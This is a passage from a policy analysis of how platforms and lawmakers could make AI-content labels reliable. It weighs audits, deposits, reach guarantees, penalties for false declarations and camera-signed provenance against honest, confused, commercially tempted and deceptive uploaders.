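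A yes-or-no label also puts posts made entirely by AI in the same category as posts AI only helped with. Suppose AI makes 50 of 1,000 posts outright and helps a little with another 50, and everyone declares. Half of the labelled posts are then entirely AI-made. If AI later makes 100 of the 1,000 outright and helps with 700, then 800 posts have a label, and only one in eight of those is entirely AI-made.

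Listeners care whether AI generated a track or only assisted with it. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54 per cent found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45 per cent found it acceptable to use AI to produce, mix or master one. 80 per cent wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, but if the labels look the same, listeners can't apply their own standard.

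Creators who use only a little AI lose out when they share a label with those who use a lot. Suppose viewers would value an entirely AI-made post at 0.5 and a lightly assisted one at 1 if they could tell them apart. Because they can't, they value every labelled post at the average. If all 800 creators declare, the average is 0.94, and a light user loses 6 per cent by declaring. If half of the light users stop declaring, the loss for the rest rises to 11 per cent, and if nine in ten stop, it rises to 29 per cent. Each light user who decides that an edit was too minor to mention therefore increases the loss for those who still declare.

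If everyone keeps declaring AI use, a label will do little to discredit a post, whether or not its creator is honest. If four posts in five are labeled "AI info" and most of those are genuine pictures with small edits, a viewer has little reason to reject a labeled video of a bombed city, since the uploader may only have sharpened real footage. Someone who posts a fabricated air strike could then declare it truthfully and still fool many people, which was impossible while labels were rare and viewers took them as a warning.

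## Rule designs that hold up better against liars

Viewers learn little from a label that four posts in five carry. A platform or a lawmaker can respond by asking fewer people to declare, or by making lies less attractive. In the formula for the uploader's choice, a rule makes lying less attractive if it raises f (the share of its value that an item keeps under a label), β (the chance of detection) or the penalty, or if it lowers what an item earns without a label. Meta's rules did little of this at the time of the Haifa case. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* concludes that Meta's two ways of labelling a video, self-disclosure and referral to its policy team, were "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount and speed of AI content.

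### A narrower duty and a more exact question

If a platform requires declarations only for realistic content that could mislead people, most people who use a little AI have nothing to declare. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, AI made 100 and helped a little with another 700. If none of that help could mislead anybody, this rule cuts the number of labelled posts from 800 to 100, and viewers can again take a label to mean that AI made the whole post. The finance creator who extended pictures to fit a page no longer has to choose between a damaging label and a lie. The compliance rate would also rise without anyone becoming more honest, because not declaring a minor edit would no longer break the rule.

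Instagram's December 2026 rule goes some way towards this by exempting minimally edited images and obviously unreal content, such as the AI soap operas about quarrelling fruit that Harrison Dupré describes. But narrow duties tend to widen again. YouTube now also requires creators to declare AI-generated music when it is the main focus of a video, although enjoying a song doesn't mean a listener has been misled about a real event. Many platforms haven't defined what their rules cover. LeeYouk, citing the review by Gao and colleagues, notes that only 9 of 40 platforms explicitly define AI-generated content or a related term.

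The wording of the question matters too. MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* compares YouTube's old and new questions. Both list the company's original three cases, such as a real person appearing to do something they didn't. The old question asked whether any of these described the content, while the new one asks whether the creator used AI to produce them. The new wording makes it clearer that the rule concerns AI. But a creator who fakes a scene with ordinary editing software can now truthfully answer No, when they would have had to answer Yes to the old question.

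Both versions put the three cases behind a single Yes or No, so a creator who gets caught can claim to have misread the list. Requiring a separate answer for each case would weaken that excuse. Adding the option "someone else made this and I don't know" would help the person who reposted the fake Louvre robbery in good faith and could only guess. Liars would choose it too, so the platform would have to label such posts as of unknown origin, and perhaps pay nothing for them.

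None of this changes what a deceiver gains by lying. It helps only people who are confused, and LeeYouk's study gives some idea of how confused people remain even when the questions are very specific. The study tested a prototype news feed where creators credit their use of AI in detail. Fifteen American creators played the editor of an Instagram magazine covering the conflict between the United States and Iran. Each uploaded three images: a wholly AI-generated airstrike, a radar image of uncertain origin, and a photograph of graves, which a reporter had enhanced with AI. They had to pick a technique from a menu, and could also add the purpose, prompts and source files and mark the altered area.

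For the wholly generated airstrike image, nine of the 15 creators chose "scene simulation". The other six chose techniques such as extending a scene or enhancing an image, including one who chose audio cleanup, which doesn't apply to a still picture. For the radar image, the researchers had supplied neither an original nor a chat link, yet nine creators attached images and three attached links, all of which belonged to other tasks. The creators had been told how the images were made and had nothing to gain by lying, so their mistakes give a rough idea of how often honest declarations go wrong. The sample is tiny, but six of the 15 answers about the airstrike were wrong or doubtful, which is a high rate.

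Creators did better when they explained in their own words. One warned that the radar image was probably AI-generated because nobody had documented the attack. No item on the menu would have conveyed that. A platform that wants useful declarations might therefore ask creators what a viewer could wrongly believe, without naming techniques.

Another 15 people looked at nine posts as viewers. Fourteen said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image, but a good explanation didn't make AI images believable. In 26 of 135 judgements, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but did not trust the picture. Average credibility was 1.5 out of 5 for the fully generated example, 2.3 for the partly generated one and 4.3 for the photograph, although the pictures also differed in subject. One viewer said of AI content, "I inherently trust it less", even when the publisher declares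 it. Detailed credits may therefore do little to raise f for creators whose posts depend on being believed.

The prototype also showed, on each creator's profile, what share of their posts involved AI and what share of those they had declared. Eleven viewers said this helped them judge a creator's reputation. Such a record would give creators who are tempted to lie a reputation to protect. But a patient creator could declare a hundred harmless pictures to build a good record, then post one undeclared fake. Similarly, LeeYouk warns that an uploader might admit to removing a small object from a picture but not disclose that AI generated all of it.

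Detailed credits also take time. The creators needed a median of 17 minutes for three posts, including pauses. At that speed, the busiest automated TikTok account in the study of 354 accounts, which posted 374 videos in a month, would have needed about 36 hours to write its credits. Eight of the 15 creators thought detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future. A few exact questions are probably better for most uploads, with longer credits kept for news and politics.

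### No loss of reach for declaring

A platform has little control over how viewers react to a label, but it decides how many people see a labelled post. If a post keeps 92 per cent of its value once viewers see the label, and the platform also shows it to a fifth fewer people, the share of value it keeps, f, falls from 0.92 to about 0.74. If the platform catches one concealer in five and viewers discount an exposed concealer by a further fifth, the penalty needed to make this creator declare rises from 0.14 to 0.91 times the item's value. For a creator with an f of 0.3 it rises only from 2.74 to about 3, and for a deceiver it stays at 4. A promise not to reduce reach therefore matters most to creators who lose little from a label.

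YouTube makes this promise. Instagram also made it when it launched its optional account label, according to MediaPost, and has since stopped recommending untagged accounts that feature an AI-made person. Those accounts now get more reach if they declare than if they don't, which is a stronger incentive than equal treatment.

Equal treatment alone doesn't seem to make people declare AI content. On TikTok, labelled and unlabelled AI posts reached similar numbers of people, yet the automated accounts left most of their AI posts undeclared. Creators may not have known this, since they see only their own figures. A platform could publish the average reach of comparable labelled and unlabelled posts so that outsiders could check its promise of equal treatment.

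Even if a platform keeps a promise not to demote labelled posts, a label can reduce a post's early likes, which can lead the platform to recommend it less. The platform could correct for this by estimating how the post would have done without its label, but it would then be promoting content that viewers like less once they know it is AI-generated.

That is the main drawback of the design. Viewers who want less AI content in their feeds use labels to avoid it, and a platform can't offer them a filter and also guarantee creators that a label won't reduce their reach. Deezer and Snapchat have sided with the viewers. LeeYouk's prototype tried a compromise, a mode that blurs the AI-made part of a picture and shows the creator's explanation over it until the viewer chooses to look. This is gentler than hiding the post, but a creator who depends on the first glance would still lose viewers. A guarantee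 of reach would also cover labelled spam, so a platform would need separate rules against spam.

### Random audits with published results

In a random audit, the platform thoroughly investigates a random sample of undeclared posts, whatever its detector or metadata check found. A creator can learn to strip metadata or pick a tool that a detector misses, as the artists on the digital art platform did once they understood its predictable check. These methods don't reduce the chance of being selected for a random audit, although the investigation can still fail.

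Audits are far better at measuring the compliance rate than at deterring concealment. On the platform with a million uploads a day, 200,000 of them AI-generated, uploaders declare 60 per cent of the AI items, so 80,000 of the 880,000 undeclared posts, or 9.1 per cent, are concealed AI. If auditors examine 2,000 of the undeclared posts and establish whether each one is AI-generated, their estimate of that share will usually fall within 1.3 percentage points of the truth, which puts the compliance rate between 57 and 64 per cent. That is much better than any estimate researchers can now give for a whole platform.

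The audit has only a one in 440 chance of picking any particular post. If it were the only check, the penalty needed to deter a deceiver would be 439 times the gain. An audit deters more if the platform draws its sample from posts where a penalty would hurt. If 20,000 of the undeclared posts come from accounts that earn advertising income, examining 2,000 of them gives each a 10 per cent chance of being checked. A creator with an f of 0.3 then declares if the penalty is about six times the item's value, which a platform that controls the creator's income can plausibly impose. The Danish tax experiment is the best evidence for this approach. The threat of an audit led people to declare more of the income that nobody else reported, and nobody else reports an uploader's AI use when the tool leaves no mark.

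The hard part of an audit is determining whether a post is AI-generated. People shown clips from commercial generators recognized barely half of them, so an auditor needs other evidence, which could include the original camera file, earlier drafts or the editing project. Someone who filmed a video last week can usually supply these, but someone who reposted a clip or cleared their phone can't. If an audit of 2,000 undeclared posts finds that 1,500 are genuine and 120 are AI, and leaves 380 unresolved, the share of concealed AI among undeclared posts is between 6 and 25 per cent, and the compliance rate is between 35 and 69 per cent. The platform should publish these ranges, and it should not punish the people whose posts remain unresolved.

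Platforms publish far less than this today. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how many ordinary posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads carried the "AI info" label, counting a post only if a user saw or clicked the label. Meta describes its method as still evolving. These totals don't show how many AI posts went unlabelled or how many genuine posts were labelled by mistake, and there is reason to think both are common. Over several weeks in the summer of 2026, users reported that Instagram labelled photographs as AI when they had edited them with ordinary tools, such as Canva's background remover, while AI-made images went unlabelled, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026). Hutchinson expects that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives. Without a published error rate, a photographer who appeals a label can't show that the system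 often errs.

Some creators who are tempted to lie declare AI content only because they overestimate the chance of detection, and they may stop if the platform publishes its error rates and they learn that the chance is 14 per cent. Keeping the rates secret won't prevent this for long, because journalists and researchers already post marked files and publish how many the platforms label. A platform could also publish its false positive rate and its compliance rate but withhold the details of which AI content it misses. Wrongly accused creators would then have the information they need, and liars would learn only roughly how often others go undetected.

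Audits also help people who are confused about the rule, if the platform answers a first mistake with a correction. The burden falls on honest people, who have to find old files to prove they did nothing wrong.

### Declarers with something to lose

Advertisers, political committees and paid creators have names, contracts and money that somebody can withhold, so the platform or the state can collect a penalty from them. Neither could have collected the 133 euros that would have been needed to deter the teenager in Burkina Faso.

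Knowing who is behind an advertisement achieves little, though, unless they also have a duty to disclose their use of AI. About 70 per cent of the AI-made political advertisements in the American midterm campaign had no disclosure, although their sponsors were mostly easy to find. According to Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content*, state laws usually require a disclaimer only during a set period before an election, so an advertisement that runs earlier may need none.

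Commercial advertisers have a reason to hide AI, since disclosure cut clicks on banner ads by almost a third. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a penalty of about 1.1 times the advertisement's value is enough to make such an advertiser declare. A company that runs many campaigns would lose far more than that if the platform suspended its advertising account. Many advertisers may need little pressure to declare. In a January survey by the industry body IAB, 48 per cent of advertisers agreed that they should disclose AI-generated video, compared with 57 per cent of consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*. In a separate survey, 28 per cent of consumers named unlabelled AI content as what they least want to see from brands.

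Some AI-generated advertisements can be labeled without asking the advertiser. Meta labels advertising images that a company created or materially edited with Meta's own generative features, because it knows what its own software did. The label may appear at the top of the advertisement or only inside its menu, which few people open. When an advertiser uploads a finished picture from another tool, Meta has to rely on marks that identify it as AI-generated or on the advertiser's word.

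Paid creators are harder to check, but the company that pays them knows about the deal, just as a Danish employer knows the wages it reports. If brands had to report each sponsored video and whether it used AI, a creator who falsely answered No would need the brand to lie too. *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube will instead soon detect and label undeclared paid promotions automatically, with an override for videos it has labelled wrongly. Software can presumably recognize a sales pitch or a discount code but can't see a payment, and if creators can use the override on their word alone, the check still depends on their honesty.

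*Deposits.* A platform could also ask uploaders for a deposit and keep it if a "No" turns out to be false. LeeYouk draws on signalling theory, which separates conventional signals, whose reliability depends on other people enforcing them, from signals whose cost makes deception unprofitable. A bare declaration is a conventional signal, and a deposit would make a false declaration expensive. There seems to be no published trial of deposits for AI declarations, so the argument rests on arithmetic.

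The spam operator in the previous section earned $2 from each concealed video, faced a 5 per cent chance of detection and could replace a closed account for 11 cents. Suppose the platform also requires a refundable deposit of $40 and keeps it if it detects a concealed video. One concealed video then earns $1.90 on average but loses the operator an average of $2 from the deposit, so it is unprofitable. But if the operator posts ten videos before the platform checks any, the expected income is $19 and the expected loss is only about $16, because the platform can take the deposit only once. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of unchecked posts.

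A $40 deposit is a lot of money for a student in Ouagadougou but trivial for an intelligence service. Honest people would also lose deposits. Someone who posts 100 photographs a year, has 1% of them wrongly flagged and loses half of their appeals would forfeit $40 every other year on average. Keeping a deposit is therefore defensible only on strong evidence, such as a verified record from the generating tool.

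Platforms that share advertising income could delay paying it, which requires no cash from the creator. Suppose a creator posts daily, hides AI every time and gets paid 90 days later, and the platform keeps everything it is holding if it catches one post. The creator then keeps the income from a post only if about 90 posts in a row escape detection. With an f of 0.3, concealment stops paying once the chance of detection reaches about 1.3 per cent per post. X's rule on war videos takes away 90 days of future income, which an operator can avoid by opening a new account, but opening a new account wouldn't recover income the platform is already holding. Few platforms seem to use money in this way at present. Gao and colleagues found that most platforms concentrate on disclosure and on content that breaks existing rules, while fewer restrict what people can earn from AI content.

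Covert political operators who want influence rather than income would escape these rules, as would anyone else who posts unpaid. Platforms could cover them by extending deposits and identity checks to everyone, but that would shut out people who can't pay or can't safely give their names. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that a state could not ban anonymous campaign leaflets, so a law requiring every political uploader to identify themselves would face a serious legal challenge. A duty that applies only when someone is paid avoids most of that problem.

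### Making the false answer an offence

Someone who posts a fake video of an air strike can say that they meant it as art or satire, and a prosecutor may find it hard to prove that they intended to deceive. A false answer on an upload form that asks whether AI made the video leaves less room for argument. The prosecutor would need to show that AI made the video and that the uploader answered No, knowing this was false. The platform has the answer on record, and a generator's log may connect the video to the uploader's account. The question would have to be compulsory, because somebody who skips it has made no false statement.

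Existing laws mostly punish people for failing to label AI content. In the EU, a professional who publishes a deepfake without a label can be fined whether or not they meant to fool anyone. In China, a person who falsely answers No has failed to declare, just like a person who doesn't answer. China also prohibits people from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, which comes closer to an offence of lying about origin. American copyright law offers a more direct model for punishing lies. An uploader who wants a platform to restore material removed after a copyright complaint must state, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake.

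The offence raises the penalty an uploader faces but not the chance of being caught, and a higher penalty can achieve little on its own. Danish taxpayers already risked punishment for false returns, yet they still left out much of the income that nobody else reported. The threat of prosecution may deter an established creator or a company more than someone posting from a spare account. It won't deter an uploader whom the police can't find, and the person behind the Haifa video was in the Philippines.

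American free-speech law also limits the design. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's AB 2839, which restricted the distribution of deceptive election content. An offence of false declaration looks like a smaller burden on speech, because it would punish only the lie about how a video was made and leave the video online. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. The leading opinion found no general exception to free-speech protection for false statements, though it accepted laws against perjury, lies to government officials and lies told to obtain money or something else of value.

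An unpaid partisan who falsely denies on Facebook that a post is AI-generated is lying to a private company for no payment, so a law against that lie might well fail. A creator who earns advertising income from the video would have a weaker defense, because the lie helps to obtain money. Congress took this approach in 2013, when it responded to *Alvarez* with a law that covers only people who lie about medals to gain money, property or another tangible benefit. Political committees already file official reports, so a state could require them to list their AI-made advertisements there. A knowing falsehood would then be a lie to a public authority. Both designs reach declarers who are already identifiable but miss most deceivers.

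Any penalty would need to spare people who make honest mistakes. Several creators in the credits study chose techniques that didn't fit the picture or attached sources that belonged to something else, although they were trying to get it right. They are safe if the offence covers only knowingly false declarations, but a liar can also claim to have been confused. An exact question makes that excuse harder to use, which is a reason to settle the wording before adding any penalty.

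A government could also use the offence against its critics. If somebody films police beating a protester and truthfully answers No when asked whether the footage is AI-generated, an official can claim that it is, point to a detector's score and open a case against the witness. LeeYouk describes the *liar's dividend*, the advantage that fakes give to people who want to dismiss genuine evidence, and this law would add the threat of prosecution. Detectors sometimes flag authentic war photographs, so no court should convict anyone on a detector's score.

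### Proof of origin from the camera

Every design so far depends on finding the liar. If genuine recordings carried proof of their origin, viewers could suspect a fake because it lacked that proof, even if nobody had caught its maker.

Camera makers have begun to supply proof that a photo came from a camera. Apple's Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, signs what the camera's sensor records, according to AInauten's *Apple’s new iPhone camera mode promises to prove your photo isn’t AI*. It works only when the photographer has switched to Reference mode, so a picture without a certificate may still be real. In *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start*, 9to5Mac expects few iPhone users to need it. A news photographer or somebody documenting damage for an insurer can choose the mode in advance, but a person who looks up and sees a missile probably won't have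 it on.

Missing proof is stronger evidence that a post is AI-made when more genuine recordings carry proof. Suppose that of 1,000 posts that look like news footage, 900 are genuine and 100 are AI-made. If 5 per cent of the genuine posts carry proof, 855 genuine and 100 AI-made posts remain without it, and the chance that an unproven post is AI-made rises only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. If 90 per cent carry proof, 90 genuine and 100 AI-made posts remain, and the chance is 53 per cent. Viewers would then be right to distrust an unproven post, but they would also distrust 90 people who told the truth.

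Those 90 would include people who removed the record on purpose, as well as people with old phones and people whose copies had lost their metadata. Even without a name, the time, place and device in a signed record can be enough to identify somebody who filmed a protest. If viewers came to give unproven footage half as much weight as they do now, the penalty needed to deter a deceiver at a 5 per cent chance of detection would fall from 19 times today's gain to 9.5 times. But an honest witness without the right phone would also lose half their credibility.

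Deceivers can also get around the proof. A signature shows that a particular sensor recorded certain light, so someone can use a signing camera to film an AI video playing on a good screen. Reflections, the screen's pixels or a camera that also measures depth may reveal this. Signatures don't detect staged scenes or false captions, because the recording itself is genuine.

This design works much better as an option for honest people to show that a recording is genuine than as a reason to suspect unsigned recordings. When strangers claimed that the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu was fake, a signed original would have been a better answer than any detector. A newsroom can require signed recordings from its own photographers, whose equipment it buys, and a platform can show a notice on signed recordings. Treating unsigned recordings as suspect would be unfair while many genuine ones lack a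 signature, or before witnesses can prove that a camera made a recording without revealing who held it.

### The designs compared

These designs are easier to defend in combination. Audits have no force without penalties, penalties require a question exact enough that a wrong answer is clearly wrong, and creators who declare need to keep their audience. In the table, "nothing to hide" means people who would declare without any pressure.

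| Design | Nothing to hide | Unaware or confused | Commercially tempted | Deceiver | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow duty, exact question | Fewer posts to declare | Helps most of all | Frees those with minor edits | No effect | Fakes made without AI escape |
| Detailed AI credits | Can explain their work | Still make many mistakes | Something to protect, if profiles show a record | Can admit a little to hide a lot | Several minutes per post |
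| No loss of reach | Keeps them declaring | Little effect | Reaches those who lose little from a label | No effect | Labelled spam keeps its audience |
| Random audits, published results | Must sometimes find old files | Corrects mistakes | Works if a penalty follows and checks are frequent | Small effect | Unresolved cases; published odds can embolden liars |
| Verified parties, deposits, held income | Some paperwork | Can lose money by mistake | Strongest effect | Reaches those who want money | Shuts out people who are poor or need anonymity, if it covers everyone |
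| False answer as an offence | Little effect | At risk unless the law requires knowledge | Deters those whom the state can identify | Reaches few, and almost none abroad | Governments can use it against witnesses |
| Proof of origin from cameras | Photographers gain credibility | Little effect | Less to gain from hiding, once proof is common | Same, without anyone having to catch them | Suspicion falls on genuine footage without proof |
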